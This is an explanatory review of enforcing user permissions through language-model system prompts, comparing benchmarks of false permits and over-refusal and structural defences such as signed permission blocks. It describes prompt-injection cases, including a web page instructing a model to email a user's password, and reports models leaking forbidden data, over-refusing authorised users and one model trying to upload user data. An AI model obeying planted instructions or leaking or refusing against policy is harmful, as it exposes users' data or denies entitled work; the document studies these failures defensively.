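# User permissions in system prompts: how language models enforce them and how the controls fail

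## Permissions, prompts and the three authorisation states

A system prompt is text that an application's operator places before the conversation to instruct the language model. Some operators use it to control access by telling the model who the user is and what that user may see or do, then relying on the model to refuse everything else. This kind of access control is soft, meaning that it holds only if the model complies. The alternative is structural enforcement, where ordinary software or a separate model keeps forbidden data and tools out of reach whatever the main model outputs.

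*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) uses a hospital example to introduce its tests of access control in language models. A clinician and an office clerk each ask the hospital's assistant for a summary of the same patient's record. Hospital policy allows clinicians, but not clerks, to read such summaries. Both requests go to the same model, and suppose they are also worded identically. One prompt contains the line "The current user is a clinician", and the other contains "The current user is an office clerk". The assistant should answer the clinician and refuse the clerk, and it has only that line to tell them apart.

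### Who is asking, and what they may do

Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who a user is, from authorisation, which determines what that user may do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device, often before allowing access to something. One of the definitions NIST lists for *authorization* is "the decision to permit or deny a subject access to system objects".

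At the hospital, login software authenticates the user, and the application writes the result into the prompt as a credential, meaning anything in the input that identifies the user or specifies what the user may access. Here the credential is a role name, but it could also be a permission label or a secret key. The model cannot check it. If the clerk has borrowed the clinician's password, the prompt will give the user's role as clinician, and even a perfectly obedient model will hand over the summary. This is a failure of authentication. If the prompt correctly gives the role as clerk and the model hands over the summary anyway, authorisation has failed, and permissions in prompts work only if the model avoids this second kind of failure.

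Most organisations already have a scheme for deciding who may do what. Under role-based access control, which David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised in 1992, an administrator gives each user one or more roles and gives each role a set of privileges, as NIST's *Role Based Access Control RBAC* page describes. When a clerk moves to another job, the administrator changes the clerk's role without editing any role's privileges. Attribute-based access control applies rules to attributes of the user, the resource, the operation and sometimes the circumstances, according to the definition that Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) wrote for US federal agencies. NIST's *Attribute Based Access Control ABAC* gives the example of a rule that lets nurse practitioners in the cardiology department view the medical records of heart patients. The rule depends on both job and department, so it would not give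 a nurse practitioner in oncology access.

### One sequence of tokens

A conventional database checks the clerk's rights before it fetches anything and blocks the read if they are missing, but a language model has no such step.

What reaches the model is a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, a paper on training models to check permissions before they answer, write the input as

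$$X = \text{Prompt}_{sys}(C_u, C_g) \oplus \text{Context}(E, C_e) \oplus Q$$

where $\oplus$ is plain concatenation. $C_u$ and $C_g$ are the permissions attached to the user and to the available tools, $E$ is text that search software has retrieved, with its own permissions $C_e$, and $Q$ is the user's question. For the clerk, that means a line naming a clerk, then the patient's record, then the request for a summary, all end to end. The record that the clerk may not see is already in the input, and the operator is counting on the model not to use it.

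Marker tokens show where one part of a prompt ends and the next begins. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists the templates of five small open models. Some wrap each part in special tokens that name its role, while DeepSeek-7B-Chat uses the plain words for user and assistant. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that the same role can have an entirely different marker in another model family. A marker's effect on a model depends on how the model was trained to respond to it.

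Developers commonly train models to put system messages above user messages when the two conflict, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes such a chain of command. But *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can still internally overweight the user's request. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", with no built-in difference between instructions and data. Database programmers have parameterised queries, which guarantee that the engine never runs a user's text as a command. David C thinks prompts may never have an equivalent.

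So the model is likely to refuse, whereas the database blocked the operation. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the surrounding software picks one. The response to the clerk's prompt could be "I can't share that record" or the summary. The line naming a clerk makes the refusal more likely and the summary less likely, but the summary is still possible.

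Suppose the model refuses the clerk with probability 0.99 on each attempt. Over $n$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one leak is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is about 63% for $n = 100$. Real attempts are not independent, and an operator can configure the software to always pick the most likely token, so that the same prompt normally gets the same reply. But the clerk can reword the question, and Klisura and colleagues point out that phrasing and context alone can change a model's answer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a component outside the model should make the authorisation decision, with the model's output as an input.

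### The subset rule

To measure whether a model follows a policy, one needs a policy with a definite right answer. Li and colleagues build theirs from permission labels, short tags that each name a class of information or action. Users hold labels and resources require them. The labels a request requires are

$$C_{req} = C_q \cup C_e \cup C_g$$

$C_e$ covers the retrieved documents and $C_g$ the tools the model would have to call. $C_q$ covers the question itself, because a model may be able to answer from parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and stores in its weights, without any document at all. The policy grants access exactly when

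$$C_{req} \subseteq C_u$$

that is, when the user holds every label the request needs. Extra labels do no harm, and one missing label is enough for a refusal.

Say the patient summary draws on consultation notes and laboratory results, so $C_{req}$ = {notes, labs}. Four people ask for it:

| User | Labels held ($C_u$) | Missing | State | Correct response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician | notes, labs, appointments | none | matched | summary |
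| Office clerk | appointments, billing | notes, labs | mismatched | refusal |
| Medical student | notes | labs | mismatched | refusal |
| Website visitor | public | notes, labs | public | refusal |

The authorisation state depends on whether the user's labels, $C_u$, cover those the request requires, $C_{req}$, and whether the user holds any real label. In the matched state, the user's labels cover the request, so $C_{req} \subseteq C_u$. In the mismatched state, the user has real permissions but they do not cover the request, so $C_{req} \nsubseteq C_u$ and $C_u \neq \{c_{pub}\}$, where $c_{pub}$ is a special label for people with no permissions. In the public state, the user has only that label, so $C_u = \{c_{pub}\}$. The policy requires a refusal in both the mismatched and public states, but Li and colleagues expect the mismatched state to be harder for a model because it has to compare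 two sets of labels instead of just noticing that the user has no permissions.

The authorisation state depends on both the user and the request. The clerk who is mismatched for the summary is matched when asking for tomorrow's appointments. If visiting hours require no label, then $C_{req}$ is the empty set, which is a subset of every set, so the rule allows the website visitor to see them. Li and colleagues train their models to refuse in every public case, which agrees with the subset rule only for requests that need at least one label.

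The paper prints the mismatch condition in two incompatible forms. One passage correctly gives $C_{req} \nsubseteq C_u$, but two others reverse the sets and give $C_u \nsubseteq C_{req}$. For the users in the table, the reversed condition would count the clinician as mismatched, because the clinician holds an appointments label that the summary does not need. It would also let the medical student through, because the student's single label is in $C_{req}$.

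Klisura and colleagues reach much the same rule in their work on databases. Their models translate a question into a query, and a query complies with the policy if every table and column it uses is on the user's list. The correct decision is PERMIT if some compliant query answers the question and DENY otherwise. If a user can access the table of students but not its email column, the model should refuse a request for students' email addresses.

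This version shows a difficulty that the label notation hides, which is that the clerk's question does not specify $C_{req}$. A computer can easily compare the two sets once it has both, but something must first work out that "how is the patient in bed 12 doing?" requires notes and labs. Klisura and colleagues can determine the right answer for their test questions because each one comes with a known query, which a deterministic program checks against the policy. A free-text request for a summary has no such query.

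### Two ways to be wrong

A model can make two errors when it decides whether to grant a request. A false permit is an answer or action that the policy forbids, such as giving the clerk the summary. An over-refusal is a refusal of a request that the policy allows, such as turning the clinician away. The false permit rate is the share of forbidden requests that the model grants, and the over-refusal rate is the share of allowed requests that it refuses.

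Neither the false-permit rate nor the over-refusal rate means much alone. If an assistant receives 100 requests for patient summaries from clinicians, who are authorised to see them, and 100 from clerks, who are not, it can avoid all false permits by refusing everyone, but it then makes 100 over-refusals. An assistant that answers everyone makes no over-refusals but 100 false permits.

Combined scores can also make the useless system look good. Klisura and colleagues report an F1 score for refusals, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of refusals that were correct) and recall (the share of forbidden requests that the model refused). On the 200 requests above, the assistant that refuses everyone has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. A refusal F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test is therefore no evidence that a model used the policy at all.

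Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates telling cases apart from merely refusing more. Let $H$ be the share of forbidden requests that the model refuses, $FA$ the share of allowed requests that it refuses, and $z$ the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)]$$

Here $d'$ measures discrimination and $c$ is the threshold for refusing, so a lower $c$ means the assistant refuses more readily. If an assistant refuses 90% of the clerks' requests and 10% of the clinicians', its $d'$ is 2.56. Suppose the operator then adds a stern sentence to the prompt, and the refusal rates rise to 97% and 25%. False permits fall from 10% to 3%, but $d'$ is still 2.56. The assistant refuses both groups more often and distinguishes between them no better than before.

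Real system prompts seem to work largely in this way, at least for harmful requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts. All 13 refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. Making the instructions more explicit, and then adding a default for doubtful cases, lowered the average $c$ from 0.51 to 0.36 but did not significantly change $d'$ (2.36 to 2.41). The evidence is much stronger for the ten open-weight models, which were given 850 requests under each prompt, than for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were given 28 to 30. The labels are also noisy. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, did the first round of classifying responses, and one human rater agreed with the final labels 69%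 of the time on a sample from the three frontier models.

System prompts may well affect decisions about permissions differently from decisions about harm. A model can often tell a harmful request from a harmless one by reading it, so the system prompt adds little except a push towards refusing. But the clinician and the clerk send identical requests, and only the system prompt identifies which of them is asking. Without the line that names the user, the two inputs are identical, so $H$ equals $FA$ and $d'$ is exactly zero, however strict the rest of the prompt is. A better-written permissions prompt could therefore plausibly improve discrimination as well as shift the threshold.

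## How a permission is written into a prompt

After the hospital clerk logs in, the hospital's software looks up the clerk's role, adds it to the prompt and calls the model. These steps are ordinary programming, but a mistake in any of them can give the model the wrong credential.

### From login to answer

After a user logs in, an application normally uses a session record or a signed token to identify them in later requests. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) describes a similar system for agents, which are language models that can call tools, such as a function that issues refunds. Each agent has a signed token that names its role. The design depends on a trustworthy issuer, because anyone who steals the signing key can create a token for any role.

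The role lookup can return an outdated role. Suppose the application copies a nurse's role into the session on Friday, and the nurse moves to the billing office on Monday. The prompt still lists the user as a nurse, so the model applies the wrong permissions. The same thing happens in a long conversation if its system prompt was written before the move. Looking up the role and rebuilding the prompt for every request fixes both problems.

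Naming the user's current role in the prompt does not update access rules that the model learned in training. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models (trained them further on examples) to answer or refuse according to the user's role in an invented organisation with 20 roles. They acknowledge that their method does not cover adding or changing roles after training. If a hospital with such a model decides to let clerks read laboratory results, the model will still apply the old rules, even when the prompt correctly identifies the user as a clerk.

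Assembling the prompt is the step with the most room for error. The software fills in a template, and it can leave the role blank, take another user's role from a shared cache, or paste an outside document into the part meant for the operator's instructions. *Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) describes applications whose prompts combine text from many sources through several workflows, such as a recruitment site that inserts applicants' CVs. Uppala calls the need to generate a correct prompt for every role and request "a fragile dependency on runtime prompt assembly".

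Conventional access-control code normally rejects a role it does not recognise, but a model may accept one that resembles a valid role. Almheiri and colleagues corrupted some role names, turning "1.2" into "01.02" or "one.two", and counted a refusal as correct. Across 18 combinations of model and training method, tested on two datasets, average refusal rates ranged from 28% to 67%. The models were small text classifiers and open language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, all trained for this task.

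### Five forms of credential

If all of this goes right, the model receives a correct credential but still has to act on it. How much work that takes depends on the credential's form.

| Form | Who writes it | Must it stay secret? | What the model must work out | Length in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role sentence | the application, from the user's account | no | what the role allows and what the request needs | about ten tokens |
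| Written policy or list of allowed tools | a developer writes the template and the application fills it in | no | what the request needs and whether the policy allows it | grows with the policy, to thousands of tokens |
| Permission labels as new tokens | the application, after a developer has added the labels to the model's vocabulary | no | which labels the question needs and whether the user holds them | one token per label |
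| Secret key string | the model's owner issues it and the user supplies it | yes | whether the key is present and whether the question is restricted | ten tokens in one design |
| Encrypted or signed permission block | software on the user's device or the server | the private key must | nothing, if the server makes the whole decision | the permission plus a key or signature |

A role sentence is the shortest form because it leaves out the policy. Almheiri and colleagues' software puts "Position:" and the role in front of the user's question, inside the user's message. Users cannot edit that line, but they can type an imitation of it. The researchers tried writing the role as a number, a job title and the full chain of titles down from the chief executive. A model with no training on the organisation can get some meaning from a title, but it needs an explanation of a number such as "1.1".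 The model can guess that billing clerks should not read consultation notes, but hospitals may differ on what a medical student can see, and it cannot work out a particular hospital's rule from general knowledge.

The obvious remedy is to write the policy out. Uppala's template states the agent's domain, such as payments, lists the authorised tools by name and forbids all others "regardless of how the task is framed". The model no longer has to infer the policy, but it must still work out which tool the task needs and check that tool against the list.

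Uppala estimates that a registry of 500 tools would need a 25,000-token allowlist in each request, or 50 tokens per tool. That looks high for Uppala's template, which lists only tool names. A name like `stripe_create_refund` takes a handful of tokens, so 50 seems closer to the length of a name with a description. At ten tokens a name, the list would take 5,000. The application has to send the list with every request, so 1,000 requests a day would use 5 million tokens at the lower figure and 25 million at Uppala's. Somebody also has to update the list as tools are added or removed.

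Li and colleagues, whose subset rule the previous section described, shorten the policy by adding each permission label to the model's vocabulary as a single token with its own learned representation. A standard tokeniser could split a label like "Cyber-Security" into fragments that also occur in ordinary text. The user, the tools and the retrieved documents all come with labels, so the model has to infer only the question's label before it can compare them.

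New tokens keep the prompt short, but they have no meaning for a model until it is trained on them. The operator must therefore be able to train the model, and must do so again whenever the organisation creates a label. Li and colleagues' datasets have between 3 and 1,234 labels. The labels need not be secret. Placing them in the system prompt stops users from editing them, but the application should also remove any that a user types.

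A secret key works like a password. In *SUDOLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to discuss restricted subjects only if the input contains a key of ten randomly chosen tokens, which authorised users put in the system prompt. The model needs no information about the user's job. With the 32,000-token vocabulary of Llama 2, one of the base models, there are about $10^{45}$ possible keys, so guessing the right one at random is practically impossible. But anyone who obtains the key gets access to everything it unlocks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their key is fixed and separates only two levels of access. To withdraw access from one user, the owner would apparently have to train the model on a new key and issue it to every other authorised user.

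*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) protects individual commands with a secret word. Software replaces "delete" in an authorised user's request with "toeowx", and the model outputs the real deletion command only for that word. If an email contains an instruction to delete files, the model outputs a command that does nothing. Suo calls this signing, but it involves no cryptography. The model has to recognise the word, and anyone who learns the word can use it.

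Secrets of this kind conflict with security guidance. In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, the non-profit security organisation OWASP tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control, and to keep credentials, user roles and the application's permission structure out of it. OWASP's main objection is to delegating authorisation checks to the model at all, whether or not the prompt leaks. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition warns against making hidden context the sole control for authorisation. That wording would allow a role in a prompt as an extra layer.

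### Encrypted Prompt and signed blocks

*Encrypted Prompt* (Chan, March 2025) takes the decision away from the model. It proposes attaching a small block to every user message, containing an opening marker, the current permission, a public key and a closing marker. The permission can be a single level (level 1 for reading, level 2 for writing), a yes-or-no value for each tool, or a graph of which tools may follow one another. It can also change from one message to the next, for instance according to whether the user has entered a password in the last five minutes.

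A request then goes through these steps:

1. Software on the user's device sets the permission, appends the block to the message and sends both to the server.
2. The server finds the block by its markers before the model processes the message, and checks that the public key matches the private key it holds for that permission.
3. The model generates a response, which may include a call to a tool.
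4. The server compares the call with the permission. It runs the call if the permission covers it, and otherwise refuses or asks the user for further verification.

The model has no part in either check. In one of Chan's scenarios, a user asks for a chicken sandwich recipe from a website. The server lets the model fetch the page, which needs only a low permission. The page contains an instruction to email the user's password to an attacker, and the model obeys and generates the email call, but the server blocks it. In another scenario, the user's request is harmless and no attacker is involved, but the model tries to upload the user's data. The server blocks that too. The server would treat a model that ignored the permission block the same way, so the method needs no training.

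Chan's design leaves the user's words unchanged and uses the keys to detect tampering with the permission. The method's name misled Somani and Cherukuri (2025), who write in *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* that it encrypts each user prompt. When the model runs on the user's own device, Chan drops the key and keeps only the markers and the permission.

The key check also looks weak as Chan describes it. In a standard digital signature, the sender computes a value from the message with a private key, and the recipient verifies it with the public key. Chan's device instead sends the public key itself. An attacker could presumably copy the public key for a high permission from someone else's message and attach it to a new one, so the key would have to be kept secret, like a password.

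Chan also acknowledges that the user's device has to determine the permission, and that the server will still run a harmful call if the permission covers it. The hospital faces a further gap because the server checks only tool calls. If the application has already placed the patient's record in the prompt, the model can summarize it for the clerk without calling a tool. Chan supports the proposal with worked scenarios and reports no measurements.

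Peh uses signatures in the standard way. The application wraps each segment of the prompt in a tag that gives its type, source, time of creation and trust rating, then signs the segment and these details together. A gateway verifies every signature and rejects the whole prompt if any fails. The gateway can remove the 88-character signatures before calling the model. Creating and checking two tagged segments took 2.24 milliseconds per request on a laptop. *A2AS* (2025) proposes a similar check, using a hash of each message's origin, content and metadata.

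Peh's tags record how far to trust a piece of text, but the format allows extra fields, so a tag could also include a user's permission. A valid signature would show that nobody had altered the permission since the application signed it, but not that the permission was still current. Peh's verification procedure doesn't check the age of the timestamp, so the nurse's old role would still pass verification on Monday.

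The gateway also does not make the model respect the ratings. Peh hid commands in restaurant reviews and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score the reviews. The commands worked in 260 of 300 attempts on plain prompts, and in none of 300 when Peh added the tags and told the models to ignore commands in untrusted segments. Those prompts had valid signatures, so the gateway had no reason to reject them, and the whole improvement came from the models' compliance. Peh tested the gateway's protection with a single forged tag, which the gateway caught.

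### Where the credential sits and what enforces it

Li and colleagues class SudoLM, sudoLLM and the role-aware models of Almheiri and colleagues as "prompt guidance" methods. All three train the model, although the term suggests that they rely only on written instructions. In *SudoLM*, Liu and colleagues use preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another, to tie detailed answers to the key. In *sudoLLM*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) have a small model reword each query with a vocabulary that depends on the user's group, then fine-tune the main model to respond to the difference. Almheiri and colleagues fine-tune on pairs of roles and questions.

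Li and colleagues train SudoLM themselves for their comparison and list the learning rate. They also replace the original's secret key with permission labels. This version did badly in their tests with mismatched users. A reader who took "prompt-guided" literally would wrongly count that result as a failure of instruction-only control, where the model has no training on permissions and has only the policy in its prompt.

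The confusion goes away once the place of the credential and the means of enforcement are separate:

| System | Where the credential sits | What enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uppala's written allowlist | system prompt | the model, following instructions only |
| Liu and colleagues' secret key | system prompt | the model, after training |
| Li and colleagues' labels | system prompt | the model, after training |
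| Almheiri and colleagues' role line | user's message | the model, after training |
| Saha and colleagues' rewording | wording of the user's query | the model, after training |
| Chan's permission block | attached to the user's message | the server |
| Uppala's signed token | outside the prompt | separate software that hides forbidden tools |

Where a credential is placed affects who can see, edit or imitate it, but how the permission is enforced determines what happens when the model makes a wrong decision. Two hospitals could put the same line, "The current user is an office clerk", in the same position in their system prompts. If the first hospital relies on the model to obey that line, one lapse gives the clerk the patient's summary. If the second also has its records server check the clerk's role before releasing anything, the record never reaches the prompt, so the model can't reveal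 it even if it makes the same mistake.

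## How reliably models apply a policy they are given in words

Suppose a hospital clerk logs in under their own account and asks for information that clerks may not see. The system prompt correctly states the clerk's role and the hospital's policy, and nobody is trying to trick the model. Published error rates for this situation range from below 1% to more than 70%, depending mostly on the model and on how much it has to work out for itself.

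### Two rules

*ACCESS DENIED INC* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, 2025) tested models on a very simple company policy. Employees may see all of their own data, but they may see someone else's only if they work in human resources or supervise that person. Each prompt contained these rules with examples, the record of the employee being asked about, five other employees' records and a question, such as what that employee earns. The model could reason freely, but its answer had to be either the bare fact or a fixed refusal sentence, so software could grade nearly every reply. Seven models each answered 10,500 questions.

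| Model | Authorised requests answered correctly | Supervisors' requests answered correctly | Unauthorised requests correctly refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-2 | 96% | 81% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 59% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 95% | 90% | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 33% | 35% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 84% | 66% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 94% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 82% | 10% |

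Llama 3.3 70B has the best score on authorised requests because it answers nearly everyone, as the last column shows. It rarely produced a malformed or invented answer, so it must have leaked the data in about three quarters of the unauthorised cases. By contrast, many of GPT-4o mini's errors were malformed or invented answers, which count as failures but don't disclose any data.

Supervisors' requests are authorised too, but the model has to find the supervisor's name in the record and match it to the user. GPT-4o got 59% of these requests right, against 84% of authorised requests overall. Llama 3.3's accuracy barely dropped, as one would expect if it hardly checks who is authorised.

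The unauthorised requests probably include some adversarial ones, so the last column may not reflect only honest users. Fazlija and colleagues also wrote questions that imitate the format of the system prompt, but each model's overall score is exactly the average of its authorised and unauthorised scores, with no separate component for those questions.

### Several permissions at once

OrgAccess, a 2025 benchmark, increases the number of rules that apply to one request. It started with about 70 kinds of permission drafted from NIST's security frameworks, which a panel of practitioners cut to 40, including limits on location, expiry dates for contractors and spending ceilings. Of its 70,000 items, 40,000 are easy and depend on a single permission, 10,000 are medium and combine three, and 20,000 are hard and combine five. The model reads the user's role and permissions, then a request, and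 answers "full", "partial" or "rejected". "Partial" is correct when the policy allows only some of what the user wants, such as sales figures for two of three countries.

Ten open models with 4 to 24 billion parameters were 46% to 66% accurate on the easy split, 24% to 49% on the medium split and 13% to 22% on the hard split. For GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the published results are F1 scores for each of the three answers. GPT-4.1 scored 0.72–0.86 on the easy split and 0.25–0.27 on the hard split, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.72–0.81 and 0.24–0.28.

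All ten open models scored lower on the hard split than a program that always gave the most common correct answer. With three possible answers, such a program would be right on at least a third of the items. Difficulty alone can't explain scores below that level. One cause may be that every model the builders examined tended to answer "partial" when the policy clearly called for one of the other two answers.

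The answer key may be another cause. Mistral Small 3.1, a language model, generated most of the items and their expected answers, and people then checked and corrected some of them. In one published example, a recruitment contractor asks to update and publish a job description. Neither action is on the contractor's list of permitted actions, and according to the accompanying explanation the model must reject the request, yet the expected answer is "partial". Mistral Small 3.1 also had the highest accuracy of the ten open models on every split, as would be expected if the key partly reflects how that model tends to answer.

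Klisura and colleagues reran OrgAccess with GPT-4o-mini and found a much smaller drop from the easy split to the hard one. The average F1 over the three answers fell from 0.29 to 0.20, compared with 0.62 to 0.19 in the original results for the same model. The original prompt explained when "partial" was appropriate, and the single-step prompt in the rerun apparently did not. Combining permissions probably makes the task harder, but the two experiments give very different estimates of how much.

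### Database questions under four roles

The database tests by Klisura and colleagues have more trustworthy correct answers, because a program checks each question's known query against the policy. The questions come from two public collections, Spider and the more complex BIRD, and the queries are in SQL, the standard database language. The researchers gave every database four roles: one can read everything, one can read only some tables, one can read only certain columns of every table, and one can read a few non-sensitive tables. Combining questions with roles produced 19,600 cases on Spider and 35,800 on BIRD.

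They compared three designs:

- With a single prompt, the model sees the database's structure, the policy, the user's identity and the question. It either writes the query or gives a fixed refusal.
- In the two-step pipeline, a generator writes the query without seeing the policy. A verifier, also a language model, then reads the query, the user's identity and the policy, and decides whether to let the query through.
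- Fine-tuning trains one model on examples of permitted queries and refusals.

A system's false permit rate is 1 minus its recall. LLaMA 3.1 8B, with a single prompt and no worked examples, has a recall of 0.577 on Spider, so it permits about 42% of what it should refuse. The table gives the false permit rate for all the untrained systems, with the refusal F1 in brackets.

| Model | Examples in prompt | Spider, single prompt | Spider, with verifier | BIRD, single prompt | BIRD, with verifier |
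| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 29% (0.797) | 14% (0.877) | 24% (0.701) | 5% (0.852) |
| GPT-4o-mini | yes | 17% (0.832) | 14% (0.775) | 27% (0.780) | 38% (0.720) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | no | 8% (0.832) | 13% (0.883) | 6% (0.757) | 5% (0.851) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | yes | 42% (0.717) | 32% (0.754) | 15% (0.644) | 27% (0.705) |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | no | 42% (0.713) | 12% (0.871) | 17% (0.633) | 7% (0.839) |
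| LLaMA 3.1 8B | yes | 43% (0.724) | 37% (0.731) | 17% (0.647) | 16% (0.764) |
| Mistral 7B | no | 44% (0.599) | 16% (0.874) | 39% (0.552) | 13% (0.816) |
| Mistral 7B | yes | 40% (0.327) | 26% (0.717) | 56% (0.467) | 40% (0.705) |

LLaMA 3.1 without examples permits fewer forbidden requests on BIRD than on Spider (17% against 42%), but its precision is also lower (0.511 against 0.935), which means that nearly half of its refusals on BIRD are wrong.

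Klisura and colleagues conclude that the pipeline consistently outperforms the single prompt. Judged by F1, it does so in all eight comparisons without examples. With examples, GPT-4o-mini does worse in the pipeline on both datasets. On Spider it refuses slightly more of the forbidden requests but many more of the allowed ones, and on BIRD its false permits rise from 27% to 38%. False permits also rise in two comparisons where F1 improves, both with the DeepSeek model. An operator who cares mainly about leaks would therefore have been worse off with the verifier in three of the sixteen comparisons.

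The choice of verifier matters a great deal. GPT-4o-mini seems to have been the verifier for every row of the table, so the large gains for LLaMA and Mistral probably came from having a different model check their work. When LLaMA checked its own Spider queries, its F1 was 0.656, below the 0.713 it had reached with a single prompt. It refused 93% of the forbidden requests, but its precision was only 0.508. If half of the test requests were forbidden, as in the paper's training data, it also refused about 90% of the allowed ones.

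The pipeline did improve the queries themselves. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini returned the right result for 42% of the Spider requests it correctly permitted with a single prompt and 68% of those it correctly permitted in the pipeline, presumably because the pipeline's generator only had to write the SQL and didn't have to apply the policy. Both designs normally asked the model to work out what the question or query needed before deciding. Without that step, GPT-4o-mini's best F1 on Spider fell from 0.832 to 0.743 with a single prompt and from 0.877 to 0.798 in the pipeline.

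Mistral 7B sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced all or part of the forbidden query. On large databases, models also invented columns or substituted similar ones, so the query no longer matched the policy they were supposed to check it against.

### Longer policies and unfamiliar databases

A real organisation's policy can be long, and models did worse with longer policies in tests by Klisura and colleagues. They sorted the BIRD cases into three groups, with policies averaging about 2,700, 8,000 and 22,700 characters. From the shortest group to the longest, F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.63 for a single prompt (GPT-4o-mini with examples), from 0.90 to 0.69 for the pipeline (GPT-4o-mini without examples), and from 0.77 to 0.55 for a fine-tuned Mistral 7B. The 0.55 is probably too high, because the precision and recall printed beside it give an F1 of 0.46.

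The single prompt and the fine-tuned model leak more when policies are longer. Judging by recall, their false permits rise from 8% to 31% and from 10% to 53%, respectively. The pipeline's results on long policies are inconsistent. Its recall is 0.974, which would mean that it almost never leaks and that the whole decline comes from over-refusal, but the same table lists a leakage rate of 33% for the same cases.

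Length may not be the only cause, because the databases with long policies also have many tables. Still, 22,700 characters is only about 6,000 tokens, roughly a quarter of Uppala's estimate for a list of 500 permitted tools.

Models fine-tuned on role-specific versions of Spider questions did very well on new Spider cases but much worse on BIRD, a dataset they had not trained on. The fine-tuning used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Mistral 7B reached an F1 of 0.933 on Spider, the best result in the study, with 7% false permits, but its F1 on BIRD was only 0.663. LLaMA 3.1 fell from 0.878 on Spider to 0.646 on BIRD.

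Mistral's 0.663 is no better than the score a model would get by refusing every request on a test where half the requests are forbidden. If the BIRD requests are split that way, the fine-tuned Mistral refused 81% of the forbidden ones and 63% of the allowed ones, so it still refused often but had lost most of its ability to distinguish between them.

*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same after training Qwen2.5-14B on Spider. On LiveSQLBench, a harder collection, the trained model refused 89% of forbidden requests, up from 28%. But it also refused roughly two thirds of the allowed ones, and the share of allowed requests that it answered correctly and within the policy fell from 10.5% to 3.5%. A model fine-tuned on one organisation's databases may therefore not have learned to read policies in general.

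### Larger models of 2025

Most of the models so far are small, but Fei and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their July 2026 benchmark. They used a language model to generate plausible roles and policies for 53 databases, and kept a set of roles only if at least three of four human annotators approved it. This produced 21,502 combinations of question and role. The policies specify which operations a role may perform on which columns, and LiveSQLBench includes commands that change data as well as read it. They gave every model a single prompt without examples.

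The table gives violations, then over-refusals, as percentages of all requests. A violation is a query that the model wrote when it should have refused, or a query that broke the policy while answering an allowed question.

| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2.6 / 2.0 | 10.5 / 0.7 | 17.8 / 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 / 3.0 | 7.7 / 1.8 | 13.3 / 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoning | 2.1 / 2.4 | 8.8 / 1.4 | 26.8 / 6.1 |
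| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9 / 2.1 | 21.2 / 0.9 | 35.3 / 3.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Coder | 33.6 / 0.6 | 49.9 / 0.1 | 45.2 / 2.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.1 / 0.9 | 33.4 / 1.7 | 60.4 / 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 49.7 / 0.0 | 65.9 / 0.0 | 73.2 / 0.8 |
| *Share of requests that the policy forbids* | *47* | *65* | *76* |

These figures are shares of all requests, so they look better than the false permit rates in the earlier table. Dividing by the share of forbidden requests gives GPT-5 a false permit rate of at most about 6% on Spider, 16% on BIRD and 23% on LiveSQLBench. Dividing wrongful refusals by the share of allowed requests makes Claude Sonnet 4.5 look much stricter, since it refused roughly 36% of the allowed requests on LiveSQLBench. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B never refused an allowed request on Spider or BIRD, and its violation rates are almost exactly those of a model that ignores the policy.

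The reasoning version of DeepSeek had a 2% violation rate on Spider, compared with 34% for the coding version. This is evidence against Fei and colleagues' suggestion that training for reasoning weakens refusals. Their evidence is a single 7-billion-parameter SQL model that was no safer than the model it was built from.

Not every violation exposes forbidden data. About 65% of GPT-5-mini's violations on BIRD used only columns that the user was allowed to read. In these cases, the model should have refused but instead wrote a query that did not answer the question, and the user may trust the wrong result. The model wrote queries that used forbidden columns for about 4.5% of all requests.

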